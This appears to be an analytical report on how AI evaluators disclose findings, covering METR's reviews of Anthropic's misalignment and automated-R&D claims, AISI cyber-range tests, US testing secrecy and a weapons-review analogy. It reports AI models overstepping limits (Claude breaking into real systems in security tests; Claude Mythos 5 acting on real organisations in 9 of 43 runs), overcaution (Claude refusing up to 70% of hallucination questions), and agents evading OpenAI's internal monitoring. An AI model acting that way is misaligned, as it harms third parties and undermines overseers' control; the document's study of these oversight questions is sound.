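Each evaluator that learns a developer's secrets is another organisation that could leak them, so evaluators must protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, so even their colleagues may not know which developer they are working with. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data through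 a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses.

### METR's qualified agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has more than 60 pages on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other forms of misalignment. Claude, the company's own model, also reviews the argument in that section, but this is a poor substitute for an outside opinion.

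Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims but could not look for evidence Anthropic had overlooked.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The models' capabilities keep growing, so the conclusion may not hold for the next model, even if Anthropic's precautions stay just as good.

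The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, so they had little reason to be reassured when those methods found none.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit them, since an account of what a monitor missed could teach someone to evade it. But a careful outsider who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

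Much the same happened with the part of the report on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, the company wrote that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

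In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public sentence would have given readers little reason to suspect this.

In both cases the withheld material was less reassuring than the published text. Two cases from one report by one company don't establish a pattern, and METR might not have mentioned redactions that made Anthropic look worse than it was. But the two cases show that redactions can change a reader's overall impression.

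### What readers can infer from a redacted report

The November assessment of Anthropic's research speed is the best test because so much of the evidence is missing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On Anthropic's version of a public index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

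Readers can therefore see how uncertain METR is. They can also see a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on secret information, which is that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because this information could help other developers move faster.

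A reader can tell from this which subjects the hidden evidence concerns and that the conclusion depends heavily on it, but not what the evidence shows. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and an outsider has little basis for disputing that estimate.

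Such caution is easily lost. For example, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) included a summary that said, without qualification, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

When a planned check is dropped, the published report has no redaction to show that something is missing. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows about it only because METR reported it. Evaluators should therefore publish the questions they set out to answer along with their answers, and say who dropped any question that went unanswered.

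### Changes that followed from confidential access

Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, and had announced three. While collecting transcripts for METR in August 2026, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

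OpenAI changed its practice too. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. OpenAI had also not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company has since announced that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

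Confidential review can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text, and promised another update if the published text was materially different. Both versions of the review are public, so outsiders can see what changed.

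These results are better than any on public record from an exchange of weapons reviews. The OpenAI case is the strongest, because the researchers could attack a working system instead of reading a description of it.

### What the British government's testers publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI says that within about two years it had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems. It has no legal power to demand a model before release, so it relies on developers to cooperate.

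One of its methods is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack, from first entry to final goal. On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the simulated company's network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

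The institute listed conditions that made the task easier. The models ran with their safeguards off, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, so the result may overstate what they could achieve from the planned starting point. The disclosure includes this caveat, but only repeating the test without the error would show how much difference it made.

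The institute also published the cost of the runs, with a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's security staff can learn from this figure, but not from a success rate, that money would hardly limit the number of attempts.

Earlier reports contain similar detail. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The report also shows how progress varied with the amount of text the model could process and how many runs each model had. Some averages for the longest attempts come from only five runs. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lack some protections of well-defended networks, including defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms.

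Private evaluators publish comparable figures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one test, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level. A single overall score would not have shown that the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

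AISI has also disclosed a more embarrassing failure. It had deliberately left internet access on while testing Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident in August 2026. In October, AISI and Anthropic released their own investigations at the same time, so readers could compare the tester's account with the developer's. That month AISI also described the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

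The institute discloses its methods, findings and part of its evidence, including mistakes that weaken its results. It still chooses what to publish, so a reader who sees only the published tests cannot know how typical they are.

### Secrecy about the American framework

The American government used to publish similar work. The American and British AI institutes jointly reported on tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

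In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

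By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A government may have intelligence about who would misuse a model, and publishing its test questions would spoil them. Neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret, including which office decides, how long it has and whether a company can appeal. If access before release works like a licence, developers also need to know what would lead a government to refuse them one. A company that has been through the process may have learned this privately, which gives it an advantage over a newcomer.

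The contrast with Britain may reflect the officials' different powers rather than a greater British regard for openness. AISI advises and cannot stop a release, so it can report frankly without committing the government to anything. American officials who publish a criterion may later have to explain why they enforced it against one company and not another.

### Joint tests by government institutes

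Governments have also compared their test methods. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched an international network of AI institutes. At the outset, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The tests covered academic knowledge, hallucination (inventing false statements) and ability in several languages.

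A second exercise, in February 2025, covered languages in more depth. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and used ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to check whether models that refuse a harmful request in English also refuse it in other languages. The network published the results, which showed that safeguards varied between languages, as did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers.

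The third exercise concerned AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The published report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, focuses on problems with testing methods and says little about how dangerous any model is.

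The network used lessons from the first two exercises to design the third, so the exchange has changed how its members test, but no developer is known to have altered a model because of it. The institutes avoided some of the difficulties of confidential access by using public tests or writing new ones, although the third exercise included some models that outsiders cannot download. As with NATO's tests of non-lethal projectiles, the institutes could compare measurements without agreeing on what to allow. The exercises do not show that governments would share what they learn about an unreleased model.

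### Exchange between competing developers

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies had already released all six models, but each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings on 27 August.

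Both reports criticized the other company's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, though it thought o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most respects. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, so they made few false statements but were also less useful.

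It is hard to say what changed after the exchange. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, which it had since released, did better on several of the weaknesses, but OpenAI had developed most of that model before the exchange. The rivalry also continued. Earlier that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service but had promised to keep access open for safety tests, which therefore depended on Anthropic's choice to allow them.

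The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a more permanent channel. In March 2025 it announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. The Forum has published these categories and some general guidance, but not how often members share information or what they do with it. An annual count of warnings sent, and of safeguards changed because of them, would help outsiders judge how active the exchange is while revealing little sensitive information.

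Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked on one of METR's investigations, doubts that private exchange between AI companies does much, because passing detailed information to a competitor is socially and legally awkward and past attempts at a private programme proved very difficult. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that staff at AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports, which would usually be more helpful if they contained more practical detail. If that is right, each redaction that protects a company from its competitors also withholds something the competitors' safety staff might have used.

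### The White House accord's auditors

More companies will soon be subject to outside checks. On 29 September 2026, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of these commitments as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they should audit against are settled.

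These dates apply to hiring auditors and setting standards, and no public deadline requires anyone to publish an audit. Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but another company's auditor could report only to that company's board or to the government. California's law requires large developers to summarise how outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model, so part of the work should still become public.

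"Auditor" and "evaluator" may also turn out to mean different things. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rules without assessing whether the rules are any good. METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring was useful because METR did assess whether the rules were any good.

### Evaluators who depend on access

A company could decline to invite an evaluator back after a bad review. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority the company could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges points out that the independence rules for accountants would probably bar people with such ties from an audit.

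METR acknowledged that its relationships with the four companies in its pilot had influenced some of its judgement calls. In November it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of that team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

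METR's experience with Anthropic is the most persuasive evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. METR criticised Anthropic's research argument in May 2026, and by August its staff were working inside the company with far more access than before. But when METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in October and November, it still agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, with billions of dollars at stake. Outsiders also can't see any criticism that an evaluator softened before publication.

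Cotra's solution is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited time make complete openness impossible. That limit can be serious, as in the November assessment, where Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would let outsiders judge METR's reasoning.

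Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold shares in the company they assess. It is also working with several evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Several evaluators are harder to influence than one, particularly if they examine the same question and publish separately, but they all still need Anthropic's permission for access.

A government can remove that dependence by law. The European Union has begun to do this by giving its AI Office the right to demand documents and evaluate models. An evaluator appointed by a regulator could criticise a developer without risking its access, though it might become reluctant to criticise the regulator. Without legislation, a company could still sign a contract that guarantees access for several years whatever the evaluator concludes, and publish the terms. That would address much of Gyges's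 complaint about revocable authority, but not the complaint about friendships.

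## Does the history of weapons reviews predict how much AI evaluators will disclose?

By December 2026, the history of weapons reviews was a fairly good guide to how the American government discloses its tests of AI models, but a poor guide to how the leading companies disclose theirs. The argument for using it as a guide runs as follows:

1. AI evaluators have the same reasons for secrecy as weapons reviewers.
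2. Those reasons apply most strongly to test methods and evidence.
3. Voluntary exchange mainly attracts participants who are already open.
4. Developers and governments will therefore publish their procedures and headline results, and show sensitive methods only to recipients they choose.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that organisations publish whatever they have no good reason to hide. But hardly any defence ministry publishes even a statement saying only that it has approved a well-known weapon, which would reveal almost nothing. A forecast based on what ministries have done, rather than on the reasons they give, would be for fewer published AI evaluation results than this argument implies.

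### Do the premises hold?

States and AI developers both have security reasons for secrecy, but their other reasons differ in importance. Commercial secrecy matters more in AI because developers are protecting their own data, whereas a defense ministry is protecting a manufacturer's. Confidential legal advice matters less because evaluations seldom contain legal opinions. Developers also risk a model learning the answers to any test they publish.

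Company reports on chemical and biological tests give some support to the premise that methods are kept secret more than other information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several of these reports with the reporting standard proposed in *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025). All of them were weak on examples of test material and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Danger explains only part of this, because a sample question about a pathogen might help an attacker but the number of attempts a model was allowed would not. Companies may leave out harmless details simply to save effort.

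For military AI, the findings of an evaluation may be more sensitive than the methods. A model evaluation describes what the model can do, whereas a weapons review reaches a legal verdict that reveals little about performance. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) gives the example of a state that finds its model can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. An enemy who learned this would start hiding its launchers differently, even without knowing how the model was tested.

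Rival states have nevertheless exchanged test evidence when a treaty required it. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow gave each other recordings of the data their missiles transmitted in test flights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this as a precedent for letting an international body require tests of AI models. The precedent shows that governments can give up secrecy about evidence if they get something valuable in return, in this case a way to check that the other side was keeping to the limits. No treaty yet gives governments a similar reason to exchange evidence about AI models.

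The premise about voluntary exchange holds only partly for AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy, which describes the abilities a company considers dangerous and how it will test for them. Openness about procedure has spread well beyond the companies that started it, reaching Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but the list includes no Chinese developer.

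Participants that were already open can also withdraw. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI published results for two OpenAI models on 1 December, so OpenAI's refusal either did not last or did not cover those models.

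### The case against the analogy

A ministry that reviews a missile is usually also its only domestic customer, so it has nobody else to persuade, and few people outside the military would use the review to decide what to buy. An AI developer has to win over businesses that could choose a rival's model. Those businesses want to know what the model can do and how easily it can be misused, and published tests help them decide. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) makes this point about government tests in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that published US government reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe products.

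The disclosure rules also differ. Article 36 does not require states to publish summaries of their weapons reviews or to hand over the full documents, and Knuckey observed in 2016 that weapons development had no well-defined system of transparency. California already requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the European Union can demand the full documents.

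Outsiders can also test a released model themselves, whereas a foreign army would have to buy or capture a missile to test it. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing it 22 days later. In its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, that its overall abilities matched those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and that its safeguards and security were mixed. AISI tested the model's hacking abilities separately, so readers can compare the two governments' results.

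Finally, only a few companies build frontier models, so a single Californian law covers several of the most important developers. Campaigners for weapons reviews have to persuade 175 treaty parties one by one.

Together, these differences explain why a system card contains so much more than any ministry has published about a weapon. But most of the differences disappear when a company uses a model only internally, or a government uses one in secret. Such a model has no outside customers, and nobody else can download it. California requires reports on internal use, but the public can't see them. The weapons analogy is therefore strongest for these internal and secret models, which outsiders know least about.

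### Reasons to expect more secrecy than with weapons

Evaluators may come to prefer private tests, because a published test can lose its value. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced a platform that grades models on data nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Keeping a test private does not always make its scores more useful. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Each benchmark gave different weights to six abilities, such as coding and safety, and each group of consumers needed a different mix. Developers adjusted their spending after seeing their scores. When the evaluator withheld the test questions and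 the weights, scores became a better guide to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but a worse one on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded. The simulation is highly simplified, and Dave and colleagues use it to generate hypotheses, not predictions. It suggests that an evaluator who hides a test still has to check that the test measures something users care about.

Military and intelligence uses are a stronger reason to expect secrecy. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told American agencies to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to fall under the order. The agencies share their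 assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and developers that offer early access can expect nondisclosure terms. Some model evaluations are therefore under much the same restrictions as a weapons file.

The two kinds of assessment could merge if an army used a frontier model to select targets. The model would probably need a weapons review, since Buchan counts a much simpler targeting system as a means of warfare. The defence ministry would then hold both the legal opinion and the test results, and would have its usual reasons to withhold them.

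### Secret evaluations or missing ones

The analogy depends on there being something to disclose. The organisation Article 36 could find only a small minority of states that conduct weapons reviews, and most of the others probably have no formal procedure. If so, few reviews are published largely because few governments conduct them, and only partly because governments keep them secret. Researchers would then need to establish whether an AI model was evaluated before asking whether the results were published.

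There has already been a case like this in AI. OpenAI was not monitoring certain reinforcement learning runs, and an outsider who noticed its silence about monitoring them might have assumed that the monitoring was confidential, when there was none.

The American testing centre, CAISI, is harder to judge. In June 2026, people expected it to keep testing models internally after officials told it to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and reports that by November it had no permanent leader. Without public reports, outsiders can't tell whether it is testing as many models as before or far fewer.

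Developers could remove much of this doubt with little effort by listing, for each model, the dangerous abilities they tested for and the ones they did not. States with no arms trade to report once did something similar when they sent empty returns to the UN Register. An entry such as "chemical weapons: tested; self-replication: not tested" reveals no test questions or scores, and a company that had skipped a test would have to say so or lie.

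There is little reason to suspect that the largest American developers run no evaluations, because their system cards describe tests in too much detail to have been made up. It is more plausible that developers with no published safety policy run none. If those developers' models are open-weight, other people can at least test them.

### Comparisons with nuclear technology, medicines and aviation

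In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that an analogy can be valuable even when the two fields differ greatly, because researchers can use it to borrow concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

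That defence works for some uses of weapons reviews, such as borrowing the distinction between disclosing a procedure and disclosing a finding, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. A forecast depends on the same causes being at work in both fields, so every difference between the fields is a reason to doubt the forecast.

The works that Hatz reviews disagree about secrecy. Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success when he tried to persuade colleagues to keep nuclear fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed. Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project, and expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology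 with Russia and China, and concluded that sharing the more complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing something sensitive. Ding's conclusion fits the weapons record, in which the most detailed exchanges took place among allies.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that inspection methods that protect secrets could largely overcome companies' objections to inspections of their AI chips, if engineers develop the methods in advance. Chips are easier to inspect than a model's behaviour, but some secrecy about evaluations also persists only because nobody has built a safe way to share the information.

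Medicines and aviation suggest a more open future for AI evaluation than weapons or nuclear technology do. Dave and colleagues write that compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports have made information in clinical trials and aviation more stable than private incentives would. Regulators can ground an aircraft or refuse to approve a drug, but no outside authority has that power over weapons. Which path AI follows may therefore depend mainly on whether lawmakers create regulators with similar power, and we cannot predict that from the history of weapons reviews.

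The forecast therefore depends on the choice of comparison, which is a serious weakness of reasoning from one case. Another is that states and AI companies differ in several ways at once, including their customers, their legal duties and the danger of what they know. We cannot tell from a single history which of these keeps ministries from disclosing more. That history also covers mainly the states that were willing to talk, because little is known about the rest.

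### Five predictions to check at the end of 2028

The table turns the analogy into predictions that could turn out to be wrong, because an analogy that fits any outcome is useless. Since the predictions date from December 2026, when earlier events were already known, their present scores are weaker evidence than the results in 2028 will be.

| Prediction | Score to December 2026 | Result by the end of 2028 that would refute it |
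|---|---|---|
| Government evaluations will be less public than company ones | Right for the United States, doubtful for Britain | The American centre reports on most new American frontier models in as much detail as their system cards |
| Governments will publish more about foreign models than domestic ones | Right for the United States | The American centre publishes at least as many evaluations of American models as of Chinese ones in 2027 and 2028 |
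| Shared test methods will spread faster than shared findings | Probably right | Most of the twelve companies on METR's list regularly exchange findings on unreleased models, but fewer than half use a common testing or reporting standard |
| Developers will publish headline results but keep most dangerous test material private | Mostly right | Most of the twelve publish the questions from biology tests they still use, or most stop publishing results |
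| Developers that disclose little will open up mainly when a law requires it | Unclear | Three or more developers that published no safety test results in 2026 do so for every new frontier model, with no legal duty |

The American evidence on government evaluations is strong. Officials told CAISI to pause its reports amid concern that criminals or terrorists could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos. That concern could justify withholding findings, but the administration has also withheld its procedure. It finished its framework for testing models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been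 partly revealed*).

The administration refused in November to release more, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June, the public learned that officials feared users could get around the model's safeguards but was given few specifics, according to an interview in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

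PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer political control probably makes it harder for the staff to resume publishing on their own initiative. Britain is the main evidence against the prediction, since AISI publishes its methods, its costs and even its mistakes. Countries also differ in how open they are about weapons reviews, and Swedish files are far easier to request than Belgian ones.

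The prediction about foreign models comes from the few weapons reviews that are public, all of which suited the government that released them. American reports on Chinese models continued after the June pause, but no comparable American report on an American model has appeared since. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out the same month. CAISI had also evaluated an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025.

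National rivalry may explain why CAISI published its reports on the Chinese models, but so may the models' openness. They were open-weight or about to be, so CAISI did not depend on a confidential agreement with the developer, and publishing revealed little that others could not find out. The reports were not simply propaganda either, since CAISI praised GLM-5.2's abilities. If CAISI tests a leading American open-weight model and does not publish the results, rivalry is the better explanation.

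Test methods do seem to be spreading, through reporting standards such as STREAM and the government institutes' joint exercises. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) began a series of technical reports in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, passes on lessons from the first companies to use safety frameworks, though the Forum acknowledged that developers still use distinct methods. The joint report on Kimi K3 is a shared finding, but it comes from two close allies, and *The GPT Dilemma* predicted that sharing between states would start among allies. Developers may be sharing far more than this score reflects, because private exchanges of findings leave no public record.

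The prediction about test material fits most system cards, but companies are less open about everything else than predicted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by an advocacy group, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not always make clear who decides. Companies have little reason to keep either secret. As with weapons reviews, some of the missing information may not have been decided.

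The same index provides the best evidence on the effect of laws. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests the law mattered, particularly for xAI, which had been among the least transparent companies in 2025. But twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, before California's law took effect, and some had done so before the European duties began. A developer that does little business in either place would be a better test, because it could publish nothing without breaking any law.
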